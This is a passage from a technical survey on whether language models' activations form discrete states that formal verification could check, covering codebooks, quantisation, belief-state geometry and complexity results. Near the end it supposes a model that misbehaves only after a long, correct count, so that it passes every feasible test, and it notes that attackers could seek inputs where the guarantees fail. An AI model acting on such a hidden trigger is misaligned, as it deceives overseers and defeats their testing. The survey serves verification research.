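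Wu and Papyan (2024) point out in *Linguistic Collapse* that a model's activations cannot always collapse to a single point for each next token. In one collection of simple children's stories, over half of the sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and about three-quarters of those continue with a comma. The model computes the same activation for that opening whatever comes next, so the activation cannot be at both the comma's point and another token's point. Wu and Papyan trained 230 models of up to 205 million parameters on these stories. The spread of activations within each next-token class shrank as the models grew and trained for longer, but it did not vanish.

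Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, measured 14 models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and divided the variance of their late-layer activations into three parts:

| Source of variance | Share in 13 models | Share in GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Ten broad categories of next token | 4–12% | 28% |
| Different next tokens in the same category | 4–13% | 4% |
| Different contexts with the same next token | 79–91% | 69% |

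The shares showed no consistent trend with size. An earlier version of the work had found a strong trend, but Abrahao traced it to a measure that falls whenever all the vectors get longer, even if their arrangement stays the same. Wu and Papyan used a measure of that kind, and the average vectors for each token got longer in their wider models, so some of the shrinkage they report may be an artefact.

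Abrahao also proves that some spread is unavoidable. Suppose a model gives "he" 90% of the combined probability of "he" and "she" in half of the contexts, and 10% in the other half. The model's last step computes the log-odds of the two words from the activation h as u·h plus a constant, where u is a fixed vector. The log-odds are about 2.2 in one kind of context and −2.2 in the other, so their activations must lie at least about 4.4/‖u‖ apart. Since "he" sometimes follows each kind of context, the activations that precede "he" cannot all be the same.

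They could still form two tight clusters. The theorem rules out one point per category of next token, but it allows a larger number of finer states. The variance shares also do not show whether the states are near-discrete, because thousands of tight clusters can have the same variance as one smooth cloud.

A further test by Abrahao gives some evidence that activations form a cloud rather than tight clusters. K-means will divide any set of points into groups, so the test compares real groups of tokens with groups in a random Gaussian cloud of the same overall shape. The real groups were better separated by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.75. This comparison is strict because the random cloud is also spread along the directions in which the real categories differ. The test also uses the average activation for each token, so it could miss tight clusters of individual activations.

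*From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes a finer division, with up to 32,000 Gaussian regions fitted to 100 million activations from each layer studied in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma's regions tended to be narrow and to follow particular tokens, while Llama's were broader and followed meaning. Kolen's objection applies because the researcher chooses the number of regions. Activations also vary along ten directions within each region, so a region is not a single state. Dividing each direction into ten steps would split one region into ten billion cells.

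### How attention pulls tokens together

Some mathematicians have studied whether attention itself creates clusters. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, treats the tokens of a text as points on a sphere and the layers as time. Each point moves towards a weighted average of all the points, with more weight on nearer ones. The points can form several groups that stay apart for a long time, but in three or more dimensions, almost every starting arrangement eventually merges into a single point. In measurements on ALBERT, an older language model, the vectors for different tokens also point in increasingly similar directions from layer 0 to layer 48.

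These clusters form within one text, and the tokens of another text may cluster elsewhere, so the theorem does not give a fixed list of states. It is more relevant to the other difficulty with transformers, that they carry forward a vector for every earlier token. If the vectors for 1,000 tokens merged into five clusters, a finite model would need to track only five vectors and the size of each cluster.

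Rigollet leaves out the feedforward parts, which can undo the clustering. Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026), in *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, add a simple trainable feedforward part and a little noise. They prove that in a very deep model whose training has fully minimised the objective, tokens stay close to a clustered state through the middle layers. Near the last layer, the feedforward part can drive them out of that state to improve the output, and a single training step is enough to start the escape. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) adds that tokens can settle at intermediate positions or oscillate if the attention pattern changes quickly enough. If real models behave like these simplified ones, merged tokens are less likely to appear in the last layers than in the middle ones.

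### Probabilities instead of states

The clearest evidence against discrete states comes from hidden Markov models. Suppose a process has two hidden states, A and B, and stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step. It emits the symbol a with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B, and otherwise emits b. An observer who starts out thinking A and B equally likely will expect the next state to be A with probability 0.74 after seeing a, 0.84 after aa and 0.43 after ab. Longer histories give many more probabilities, although the process has only two states.

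This probability is the observer's belief state, and an ideal predictor has to track it. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a small transformer on a process with three hidden states. The possible belief states form a fractal, a pattern with detail at every scale. A linear map from the network's 64-number activations to the probabilities of the three hidden states closely reproduced this fractal.

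Another process has only 36 possible belief states, and a linear map from the activations of all layers together recovered them. So the activations may be roughly as discrete as the belief states needed to predict the data optimally. If so, a model trained on text would have few states only if optimal prediction of that text required few belief states.

A finite model can still approximate continuous beliefs. In the two-state example, the belief p can be written as log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Each symbol shifts any two observers' log-odds by the same amount, and accounting for a possible change of state then shrinks the gap between them by at least a fifth. Pola and colleagues require this kind of stability, and their condition gives a finite model of about 110 states that follows the log-odds to within 0.1. The number of states needed grows quickly with the number of hidden states. With eight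 hidden states, there are 19,448 belief states if probabilities go up in steps of 0.1, and about 26 billion in steps of 0.01.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for belief states in six ordinary language models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. Each model read 20,000 letters generated by an unfamiliar hidden Markov model. A linear map recovered the belief states of 40 such processes from the activations, with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. The models also seem to use these belief states to make predictions, because their predictions became much worse when the researchers replaced the relevant part of an activation with the version for an unrelated belief.

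Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, produced text closer to ordinary writing than strings of random letters by steering a language model while it wrote. At each token, one of eight directions slightly altered the model's activations, and the active direction changed about every 20 tokens. A 110-million-parameter transformer trained on the resulting text tracked the probabilities of the eight directions with an R² of 0.49. The direction it rated most probable was correct 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer.

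It remains open whether models hold similar beliefs about natural features of text, such as a word's grammatical role. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns of a false positive in which several features, each covering a different part of some range, together form the shape that a set of probabilities would form, even if the model never represents a mixture. Such features would be closer to discrete states than a representation of probabilities would be.

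*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports mixed evidence for near-discrete states in models that read streams of numbers. The models' predictions lie on curved, continuous surfaces in activation space, but when the statistics of the stream change, the activations move between regions that attract them.

### Four clusters for four hidden states

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) directly tested whether a few discrete states summarize a transformer's activations well. The two-layer networks learned processes with four hidden states and six symbols. The activations were divided into four clusters with k-means, and each cluster was matched to a hidden state using known labels. The frequencies with which one cluster followed another on new sequences were then compared with the true transition probabilities. The table shows the average error, measured as a divergence that is zero for a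 perfect match.

| How clearly symbols reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

When the symbols were clear, the clusters matched the true states better than they matched shuffled labels. But a network with random weights did almost as well, probably because its activations already reflect the recent symbols, which give strong hints about the state. Training made a clear difference only when the symbols were of intermediate ambiguity. When they were most ambiguous, the clusters were no better than chance, even though the networks predicted almost optimally.

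Swapping activations gave more favourable results. With clear symbols, replacing an activation with one from the same cluster changed the output by 0.009 on average, compared with 0.236 for one from a different cluster, so activations in the same cluster were nearly interchangeable to the rest of the network. With ambiguous symbols, the figures were 0.001 and 0.003, so cluster membership made little difference to the output.

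Abdullah X concludes that the experiments do not support literal discrete states. The method was even given the right number of clusters, which nobody knows for a model trained on ordinary text.

### Neurons with one meaning

Discreteness might be easier to find in single neurons than in whole activations if each neuron had one meaning, but it is uncertain whether neurons do. *Evidence for feature specific error correction in LLMs* notes that researchers commonly assume language models represent more features than they have dimensions. If so, a neuron may well respond to several unrelated concepts.

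Even a neuron with only one meaning could take many values. For example, if a neuron represented only the probability that the hidden state is A, a finite model would still have to distinguish 0.43 from 0.74 and 0.84. To find out whether the values cluster, a researcher has to look at how they are distributed and how later layers respond to them.

Even if every neuron were either on or off, there would be too many combinations to list. Each feedforward layer of Qwen2-0.5B has 4,864 neurons, which could form about 10¹⁴⁶⁴ patterns. For writing specifications, it would be more useful if each neuron had a single meaning. If one neuron reliably indicated that a text contained a password, for example, a specification could refer to that neuron.

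### Typical inputs and every input

Almost all of these results describe averages. Janiak and colleagues plot the median curve for their 1,000 pairs of prompts, so up to half of the pairs could have gentler jumps than the median. They also show the range of the middle half of the slopes, but this leaves out the lowest quarter. The evidence for plateaus is good for typical prompts from English books, but a proof would have to cover even the weakest plateau, or show that no allowed prompt leads to it.

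A larger sample would not close this gap. Qwen2's vocabulary of 151,936 tokens allows more than 10⁵¹ ten-token prompts. If researchers tested 1,000 random pairs and found a plateau in every one, up to about 0.3% of all pairs could still lack one, at 95% confidence. An attacker could look for those exceptions, and the odd strings attackers use may be rare in books. None of these experiments measured how often real activations fall close to a border, where a small error could change the output.

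Nevertheless, the plateaus suggest that a network may be stable over much larger regions than current bounds can prove. The certificates for GPT-2's attention heads covered neighbourhoods that reached only a few percent of the way to the nearest other token, whereas a plateau can extend over much of the distance between two unrelated prompts. The comparison is rough because the two experiments changed different vectors and measured different effects.

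The belief-state results also suggest a different shape for the cells. A model may suppress most small disturbances while responding smoothly along a few meaningful directions. A verifier could then divide only those directions finely and try to prove that activity in the other directions stays within bounds. Nobody has shown that a language model's activations can be separated in this way for every input, and ordinary text could involve a very large number of meaningful directions.

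## Can a language model be trained to use discrete states?

A designer can make a language model use discrete states, though training on ordinary text does not seem to produce a short list of them. The designer can replace activations with vectors from a fixed list, round numbers to a few levels, or make the model record its intermediate results as symbols. Some of these methods work in models with billions of parameters. Performance suffers least when the number of possible combinations of states remains enormous, but formal verification needs that number to be small.

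### How a codebook works

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, inserted codebooks into existing transformers and then trained them further. Each codebook replaces an activation a in three steps:

1. It computes the cosine similarity between a and every code c, which is a·c/(‖a‖‖c‖). This compares directions and ignores lengths.
2. It picks the k codes with the highest similarity.
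3. It adds those k codes together and passes on the sum in place of a.

Suppose a is (3, 1) and the codes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Their similarities to a are about 0.95, 0.32 and −0.95. With k = 1 the output is (1, 0), and with k = 2 it is (1, 1). The activations (6, 2) and (3, 1.2) give the same outputs, so a small error in a does not affect the output unless it changes which codes are selected. The contraction factor λ, used earlier for cells, is therefore 0.

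The cells also have exact boundaries. Code c beats code d whenever

a·(c/‖c‖ − d/‖d‖) > 0,

which is a linear condition on a, the easiest kind for a verifier. If the codebook picks 8 codes from 10,000, each of the 8 has to beat each of the other 9,992, so 79,936 such conditions define the cell.

The choice in the second step makes training difficult because gradient descent depends on how a small change in a affects the output, and such a change usually has no effect. The standard remedy is the straight-through estimator, which updates only the chosen codes and computes gradients for earlier layers as if the codebook had output a unchanged.

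Training minimises the usual next-token loss plus a reconstruction loss, which is the squared distance between the activation a and the sum of codes that replaces it. Without the reconstruction loss, the codes can keep getting longer, because cosine similarity ignores length. The reconstruction loss changes only the codes, because letting it change the activations damaged the model.

The rest of the network has to be trained too. In a 24-layer model, training the whole network with codebooks gave a next-token accuracy of about 46% on Wikipedia text, while training only the codebooks, with the original weights frozen, gave 31%. The original activations evidently did not lie close enough to a small set of codes for the model to work well without retraining.

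### A machine with 100 states

Tamkin and colleagues first tried the method on a task with known states. They built a random automaton with 100 states, each with ten possible successors, and wrote every state as two digits. They trained four-layer transformers on sequences of these states and measured how many of the generated transitions were valid.

| Location of codebooks | Codes chosen per codebook | Valid transitions |
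|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.77% |
| Attention | 1 | 96.39% |
| Attention and feedforward | 1 | 63.65% |
| Attention and feedforward | 4 | 76.32% |
| Attention and feedforward | 16 | 91.53% |
| Attention and feedforward | 128 | 95.82% |

The rows differ in codebook size, from 2,000 to 20,000 codes, as well as in the number of codes chosen. Still, one code per codebook was clearly too few when both parts of each layer had codebooks, even though the automaton had only 100 states.

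That one-code network did learn codes for individual states. Replacing the feedforward codes for one state with those for another shifted the predictions almost entirely to the second state's successors. Replacing the code in a single layer had a much smaller effect, so the network evidently stored the state in several places. A finite model would have to track the state in all of these places, unless someone proved that they always agree.

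The network also used far more than 100 codes. On the evaluation data, the four feedforward codebooks used 11, 1,027, 943 and 247 of their 10,000 codes, and one attention head used 3,071. This is partly because, after the first digit of a new state, the network has to store both that digit and the previous state, and the automaton allows 686 such pairs.

### Eight codes out of ten thousand

For real text, Tamkin and colleagues used a 24-layer model with 410 million parameters. Without codebooks, it correctly predicted 50.52% of next tokens in Wikipedia articles. With codebooks on the attention heads, accuracy was 46.68% with 8 codes per head and 48.44% with 64. With codebooks on the feedforward layers, it was 42.47% with 100 codes. Splitting each feedforward activation into 16 pieces, each with its own codebook, raised accuracy to 48.46%.

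A model with 160 million parameters and no codebooks scored 46.75%, so the 8-code version lost about as much accuracy as removing more than half the parameters would. In the automaton test, the loss was largest when both the attention and feedforward parts had codebooks, but none of the 410-million-parameter models had codebooks on both. The codebooks also roughly halved the model's speed, even with a fast search for the nearest codes. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) criticises the method for this slowdown and for altering the standard architecture.

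Each code is discrete, but the combinations are far too many to list. The number of ways to choose 8 codes from 10,000 is

10,000! / (8! × 9,992!) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁷.

This is about 91 bits of information, compared with 16,384 bits for a vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers. That severely restricts the network, but the 91 bits are for only one attention head. The 16 heads in each layer could together produce about 10⁴³⁸ combinations.

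The residual stream then adds up the outputs of all 24 layers. In this version, the feedforward parts have no codebooks, and the attention weights inside each head are continuous because the codebook applies only at the end of the head. Because the token embeddings and the head outputs come from finite lists, the stream can take only finitely many values at each position. But a finite model might still have to distinguish sums of choices made at hundreds of sites.

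### Codebooks without a hard choice

A much larger model uses codebooks without losing performance, but it does not force its activations into discrete states. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 8.9 billion parameters trained on 5.73 trillion tokens. The model averages the activations of every four tokens and divides the average into 32 pieces, each with its own codebook of 128 codes. The codes can be combined in 128³², or about 3 × 10⁶⁷, ways.

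The model predicts a probability for each code in the next group of tokens. It then averages the codes, weighted by those probabilities, and adds the result to the ordinary activations. If two codes are 0 and 1, the average can be any number in between, so a small error in the probabilities changes the output slightly instead of disappearing.

After the first stage of training, the model scored 2.45 points higher on average than OLMo-3-7B, the smaller model its design is based on. The lead shrank to 0.59 points after the second stage. In a shorter comparison with a conventional model of equal size, it reached nearly the same training loss with 85% of the computation. These are good results for the architecture, but they give little indication of how much a strict codebook would reduce performance at this scale.

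### Rounding weights and activations

Developers already round the numbers inside language models to save memory and computing time. *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024) introduced a transformer in which each weight of a linear layer is −1, 0 or 1, times a scale α shared by the whole weight matrix. α is the average absolute value of the original weights. For the weights 0.9, −0.2, 0.05 and −0.85, α is 0.5. Dividing each weight by α, rounding to the nearest integer, and limiting the results to between −1 and 1 gives 1, 0, 0 and −1.

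*BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with three-valued weights that performs on par with leading open full-precision models of similar size. It has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens. But three-valued weights do not make the activations discrete. The earlier example relu(x) + relu(−x) has only the weights 1 and −1, yet its output takes every value from 0 to 1.

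Rounding the activations matters more for making a model finite. In *BitNet v2*, Wang, Ma and Wei (2025) combined three-valued weights with 4-bit activations, in which each entry is one of 16 multiples of a scale. They trained with 8-bit activations for 95 billion tokens, then switched to 4 bits for the last 5 billion. The table compares the 4-bit model with their 8-bit version. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Accuracy is the average over six language tasks.

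| Parameters | Perplexity, 8-bit | Perplexity, 4-bit | Accuracy, 8-bit | Accuracy, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 13.50 | 13.78 | 44.33% | 43.95% |
| 1.3 billion | 11.14 | 11.33 | 51.17% | 50.41% |
| 3 billion | 9.72 | 9.85 | 55.71% | 55.43% |
| 7 billion | 9.14 | 9.24 | 58.73% | 58.30% |

The loss is under one percentage point at every size. This result depends on a rotation that spreads unusually large entries across the vector before rounding. Without the rotation, training with 4-bit activations failed.

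Wang and colleagues also rounded the keys and values that attention reads from earlier tokens. They used 4 bits for queries and 3 bits, or eight levels, for each key and value entry, except for the first token's entries, which kept 8 bits. The accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model with 4-bit activations fell only from 58.30% to 57.69%, so each entry in the model's record of earlier text can be quite coarse.

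The running model still contains higher-precision numbers. The activation scale is recomputed for every token and can take many values. The rounding applies to the vectors that enter the linear layers, so the residual stream keeps its precision, as do the embeddings and the output layer. Even without the scales, a vector of 1,024 four-bit entries has about 10¹²³³ possible patterns, compared with 10²⁷ for the eight-code codebook. Low-bit rounding reduces performance less than the codebook does, partly because it removes much less information.

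Other projects have used 4-bit numbers in larger training runs. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports a 12-billion-parameter model, part transformer and part Mamba, trained on 10 trillion tokens. Its loss closely tracked that of an 8-bit version, though it did slightly worse on coding. In *Dory1.0-4B* (November 2026), the 4-bit numbers serve only as inputs to matrix multiplications. The weights keep 16 bits, and the developers switched back to 16-bit arithmetic for about the last quarter of training, so a model "trained in 4 bits" may not be a 4-bit model when finished.

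*QuEST* (2025) trains models with weights and activations as small as 1 bit. A survey, *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (2025), finds that binary training consistently keeps some hidden path at high precision. Because a verifier checks the finished network, this path matters only if that network still uses it, and not if it only accumulates weight updates during training. Even a network whose numbers all have one bit can be hard to check, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of bits.

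Recurrent networks, which are closest to automata, may lose more from rounding than transformers do. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) tested models with about 60,000 parameters. A transformer with three-valued weights recovered with more training, but the recurrent models did not. The comparison is inconclusive, partly because the transformers kept 11% to 22% of their parameters at full precision.

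### Reasoning in a small vocabulary

A model that writes out its reasoning already passes information through discrete tokens. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) shortened this reasoning to at most 128 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 64 new tokens that have no meaning at first. To give these tokens a use, they trained the model on written solutions but let the answer attend only to the question and the new tokens. The new tokens' positions therefore had to carry whatever the answer needed from the solution.

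With an 8-billion-parameter model, this method solved 90.8% of the problems in a mathematics test, compared with 92.6% for similar training with ordinary written reasoning. Including the answer, it used an average of 144 tokens instead of 1,671. On two tests of instruction following and question answering, it did slightly better than written reasoning. Shuffling the new tokens lowered the mathematics score by about eight points, so their order matters.

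There are 64¹²⁸ possible sequences of full length, or about 10²³¹. More importantly, the tokens are only part of the model's state. While writing the answer, the model attends to the continuous activations at the positions of the new tokens, which also depend on the question. The same 128 tokens can therefore lead to different answers after different questions. To make the tokens the complete state, a designer would have to block the part of the model that writes the answer from accessing the question or any earlier activations, which would probably reduce accuracy further.

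*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) uses a codebook for a similar purpose. It turns images of written reasoning steps into codes and adds them to the model's vocabulary. A decoder can turn the codes back into text, which could make it easier to write a specification about them.

### Transformers that convert into programs

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) made nearly every intermediate result discrete. The residual stream is a list of named variables, each with a fixed number of possible values. Each layer adds variables to the list without changing the existing ones. An attention head normally copies one variable from a single position, chosen by a rule such as "find the nearest position where this variable equals a", though some heads count matches instead. The feedforward parts are lookup tables. After training, a program converts the network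 into Python code.

One small example takes strings such as a1b2b2a, in which the final letter has appeared before, and returns the number that followed it. At each position, the first head records the previous token. At the final a, the second head attends to the 1, where the first head recorded an a, and copies it. Each position has four variables (the token, its place in the string and the outputs of the two heads) with ten possible values each, so it can be in at most 10,000 states. Only the weights of the final classifier remain real numbers.

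A Transformer Program identified names of people, places and organisations in news sentences of up to 32 words better than a standard transformer did. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 76.1, against 70.5 for the standard transformer. Both were small models trained on about 14,000 sentences. On algorithmic tasks such as sorting, the programs usually did worse than standard transformers, and the gap grew to more than 50 percentage points with longer inputs and larger vocabularies. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame the training method, because they could often write a perfect program by hand when training failed to find one.

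Training starts with soft choices, in which a head may read a mixture of variables, and gradually sharpens them until each head reads only one. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, found that moving from soft to discrete choices can destroy a good solution. One network learning to add numbers got 90.50% of whole answers right while its choices were still soft, but the Python program extracted from it at that point got 14.16% right. On another task, all five training runs exceeded 99.8% with soft choices, but only one produced a final program that was correct on the whole test set.

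In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) discretised the network's choices but not the values it stores. In their Discrete Transformer, each head copies a number from one position, and each feedforward unit typically combines two numbers into one. Search algorithms then look for a rule to describe each head and a formula to describe each unit. The network can store any real number, so it is not a finite-state model. The extracted programs are also fitted to sample data, so a proof about the program would again not automatically cover the network.

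The Transformer Programs are small enough to check completely on short inputs. Lee and colleagues examined a program that counts how often each symbol occurs in a list. It made no mistakes on its test set, but a solver found that it returned 6 for a list of seven 4s. The program had counted to seven correctly, but it could not output 7 because no training example had that answer. After adding examples with larger counts, the researchers trained five new networks and ran each on all 335,922 lists of one to seven values from six symbols. Every answer was correct, which proves that the five networks count correctly on those lists.

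On a harder counting task, the solver took about 100 minutes to check lists of six values and had not finished lists of seven after eight hours. The researchers instead ran the program on all 279,936 lists of seven values. That approach would require about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ runs for lists of 20 values.

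## Does having finitely many states make a transformer easy to check?

Every variable in the Transformer Programs that Lee and colleagues checked was discrete, yet their solver got stuck on lists of seven values. Any network on a computer is discrete in a weaker sense, because it stores each number in a fixed number of bits. In *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) point out that a recurrent network whose state is a vector of D numbers with k bits each is already a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states. With 16-bit numbers and 4,096 dimensions, it has 2^65,536 states, a number with 19,729 digits.

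Writing down one of these states takes only 8 kilobytes. A checker could therefore search for a bad state with little memory, but the search might never end in practice. Complexity theory sorts problems by how much time or memory the worst case needs as the description of the system grows:

- In NP, a counterexample is short and quick to confirm, although finding it may take exponential time.
- In PSPACE, the search needs modest memory but may take exponentially many steps.
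- In NEXPTIME, even writing down the counterexample may take exponential time.
- In EXPSPACE, the search may need exponential memory too.

A problem is hard for a class if one can translate every problem in the class into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

### How attention multiplies the states

A transformer's state also grows with the text. If a token's key and value each contain 4,096 16-bit numbers, every new token adds 131,072 bits per layer.

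Even after the vectors are grouped into cells, a table of attention's results can be too large to check. Suppose somebody has proved that each position's vector is always in one of 100 cells. Ordinary attention averages over all positions, so a table of its results for 10 positions needs a row for every combination of cells, or 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ rows. The table is much smaller if attention reads few positions. Under unique hard attention, a head copies the vector at the single highest-scoring position and settles ties by a fixed rule, such as taking the latest. Its result depends only on the current position's cell and the copied position's cell, so 10,000 rows are enough for texts of any length. Another 10,000 entries record the score for each ordered pair of cells.

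This short table can still describe a huge automaton. The automaton's state must record which of the 100 cells have occurred so far, because what the head finds next depends on them. There are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible sets of cells. If each position can hold any of 2^(kD) vectors, the number of possible sets is 2 to the power 2^(kD).

### Rounding an ordinary network

Checking a ReLU network over the real numbers is NP-complete. Rounding leaves only finitely many inputs, but Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that rounding does not make the problem easier. The standard hardness proof uses only simple numbers such as 0, 1 and ½, which almost any format can store exactly. They add that discreteness is often what makes a problem hard. For example, solving linear constraints becomes NP-complete if some of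 the variables must be whole numbers.

An earlier result suggested that rounding makes networks harder to check. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, proved that checking a rounded network exactly, bit by bit, is PSPACE-hard. Their proof encodes statements such as "for every x there is a y different from x", where x and y are 0 or 1. It gives each possible value of x its own bit. The network outputs 01 for x, a suitable choice for y is 10, and comparing them bit by bit gives 11, so the statement holds for both values of x. A statement about 30 such x's needs numbers with 2³⁰ bits, over a billion, but writing that width in the problem description takes only ten digits.

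Alsmann and colleagues show that the extra difficulty depends on this trick, which requires numbers far longer than the description of their width and a specification that can refer to individual bits. If a network's numbers are already stored in 8 bits, a counterexample is a short list of 8-bit numbers, and running the network once confirms it. The problem is then NP-complete for either kind of specification.

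Exact checking of rounded networks has nevertheless been slow in practice. Rounding turns the two straight pieces of a ReLU into a staircase, so methods based on linear constraints fail. Henzinger and colleagues checked whether a 6-bit image classifier with 52,650 parameters keeps the same label when every pixel can change slightly. The best existing method settled 93% of cases for the smallest changes and 1% for changes four times as large. Their improvements raised these figures to 100% and 56%. Much of the gain came from first computing a range for each neuron and ruling out possibilities that could not occur. Without this step, their method settled 27% of all cases instead of 81%, so checking the rounded network still required the kind of bounds that verifiers use on continuous ones.

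### Networks with one-bit neurons

Low precision has helped verification most in binarized networks, where every neuron outputs 0 or 1 and every weight is 1 or −1, or 0 if training removes the connection. Each neuron counts how many of its inputs have the right value and compares the count with a threshold. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017) was an early attempt to translate such networks into logical formulas for a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. No floating-point rounding occurs between the neurons, so a proof can describe exactly what the computer does.

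According to Jia and Rinard's *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020), binarized networks were at first even harder to verify than real-valued ones. Jia and Rinard built a solver that handles counting constraints directly, and they trained networks to have few connections and low thresholds. Low thresholds help because the solver can often stop early if four active inputs are enough to settle a neuron's output, but this is much less likely if it takes 149. The table shows the effect of penalising high thresholds in a network that recognises handwritten digits. They timed the solver on 40 images, with a limit of one hour per image.

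| Penalty on high thresholds | Average threshold | Average solving time | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 148.3 | 2,443 seconds | 98.88% |
| 0.00001 | 4.3 | 33 seconds | 97.37% |
| 0.0001 | 3.2 | 0.009 seconds | 96.97% |
| 0.0005 | 2.7 | 0.005 seconds | 96.26% |

All four networks have one-bit neurons and the same architecture, so discreteness alone does not explain why some are so much easier to check.

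With both improvements, verifying binarized networks was 338 to 2,440 times as fast as verifying real-valued networks of the same shape with a leading exact method. Binarizing reduced accuracy more on harder images. On small colour photographs, one binarized network classified 46.6% correctly, compared with 61.1% for the real-valued version.

In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) made their solver produce proofs that a separate program can check. The solver settled each of 125 robustness properties known to hold, and a formally verified checker confirmed 124 of the proofs. The checking also exposed a bug in the solver. A related program estimates how many inputs near a given one receive a different label, which is useful because a few such inputs almost always exist. Its estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true number with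 at least 80% probability.

Yang and colleagues say that solvers designed for these networks scale to thousands of neurons. A single feedforward layer of Qwen2-0.5B has 4,864 neurons, and a one-bit language model would also need attention layers.

### Fixed precision in a transformer

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied the problem of deciding whether a transformer that classifies texts as accepted or rejected accepts any text at all. Checking many specifications reduces to this problem. For example, to prove that a model accepts only texts in which every key has a suitable value, we must show that it accepts no text in which some key lacks one. The problem's difficulty depends on the transformer's arithmetic and on the length of the texts.

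| Precision | Length of text | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Grows with the logarithm of the length | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Fixed | Unlimited | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |
| Unlimited | At most n tokens, with n written as a numeral | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Unlimited | At most n tokens, with difficulty measured against n itself | NP-complete |

"Undecidable" means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every such transformer. Fixed precision makes such an algorithm possible, so finiteness helps in principle. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) uses the same two restrictions, bounded texts and fixed-width numbers, to make the question decidable for state space models such as Mamba.

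The last two rows differ only in how they measure the size of the problem. The number 1,000,000 takes seven digits to write, but a text of that length has a million tokens. Measured against the number of tokens, the problem is in NP because one run of the model confirms a counterexample. That measure is the relevant one for a deployed model with a limited context window, but finding the counterexample can still be infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 tokens.

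### A small transformer and an enormous count

Bergsträßer and colleagues prove a stronger result for transformers with unique hard attention. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two of them accept the same texts. Both results hold at fixed precision. The smallest equivalent automaton can be doubly exponentially larger than the transformer.

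The proof uses a small transformer that accepts only very long texts. Suppose that a text consists of rows, each row spells out a binary number, and each digit has a label giving its column. With two-bit labels there are four columns, and the text might begin

00:0 01:0 10:0 11:0
00:1 01:0 10:0 11:0
00:0 01:1 10:0 11:0

This counts 0, 1, 2 with the lowest digit first. The transformer accepts the text only if the count continues correctly until every digit is 1. It checks each entry in three steps:

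1. It looks at the previous entry and checks that the label has gone up by one, or returned to 00 at the start of a row.
2. It finds the latest earlier entry with the same label, which is the digit directly above.
3. It checks that the new digit follows from the digit above and the carry from the left, as in ordinary addition.

(In the actual proof, a Turing machine does the counting and the rows record the contents of its memory.)

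With N-bit labels, each row has 2^N digits, so the full count takes 2 to the power 2^N rows. For N = 10, that is 1,024 digits per row and about 10³⁰⁸ rows. The transformer's size grows only polynomially with N, because two N-bit labels are easy to compare and it only has to check whether a supplied text counts correctly. It uses attention to look up the digit above.

A recurrent network cannot look back at earlier text, so it would have to store the whole previous row in its state, which takes about 2^N bits. An automaton would need a different state for each possible row. Formally, if an automaton accepts some text, the shortest text it accepts is no longer than about its number of states. Here the shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2^N) rows, so the automaton needs at least about that many states.

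A model could use such a counter to misbehave only after a complete and correct count. It would pass every feasible test, while a finite model of it that omits the digits would falsely flag texts with mistakes in the count. This is less of a concern when text length is limited. With N = 4, the count takes 65,536 rows of 16 digits, or about a million entries, so a model with a window of a million tokens could not read a full count for any larger N.

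### Soft attention

Language models use softmax instead of hard attention, and Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how compact softmax transformers can be. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) proves that softmax transformers with fixed precision, in which each position attends only to earlier ones, can recognise exactly what partially ordered automata can. These automata never return to a state after leaving it. The parity automaton and the latch both keep switching back and forth between states, so no transformer of this kind can reproduce either one on texts of every length.

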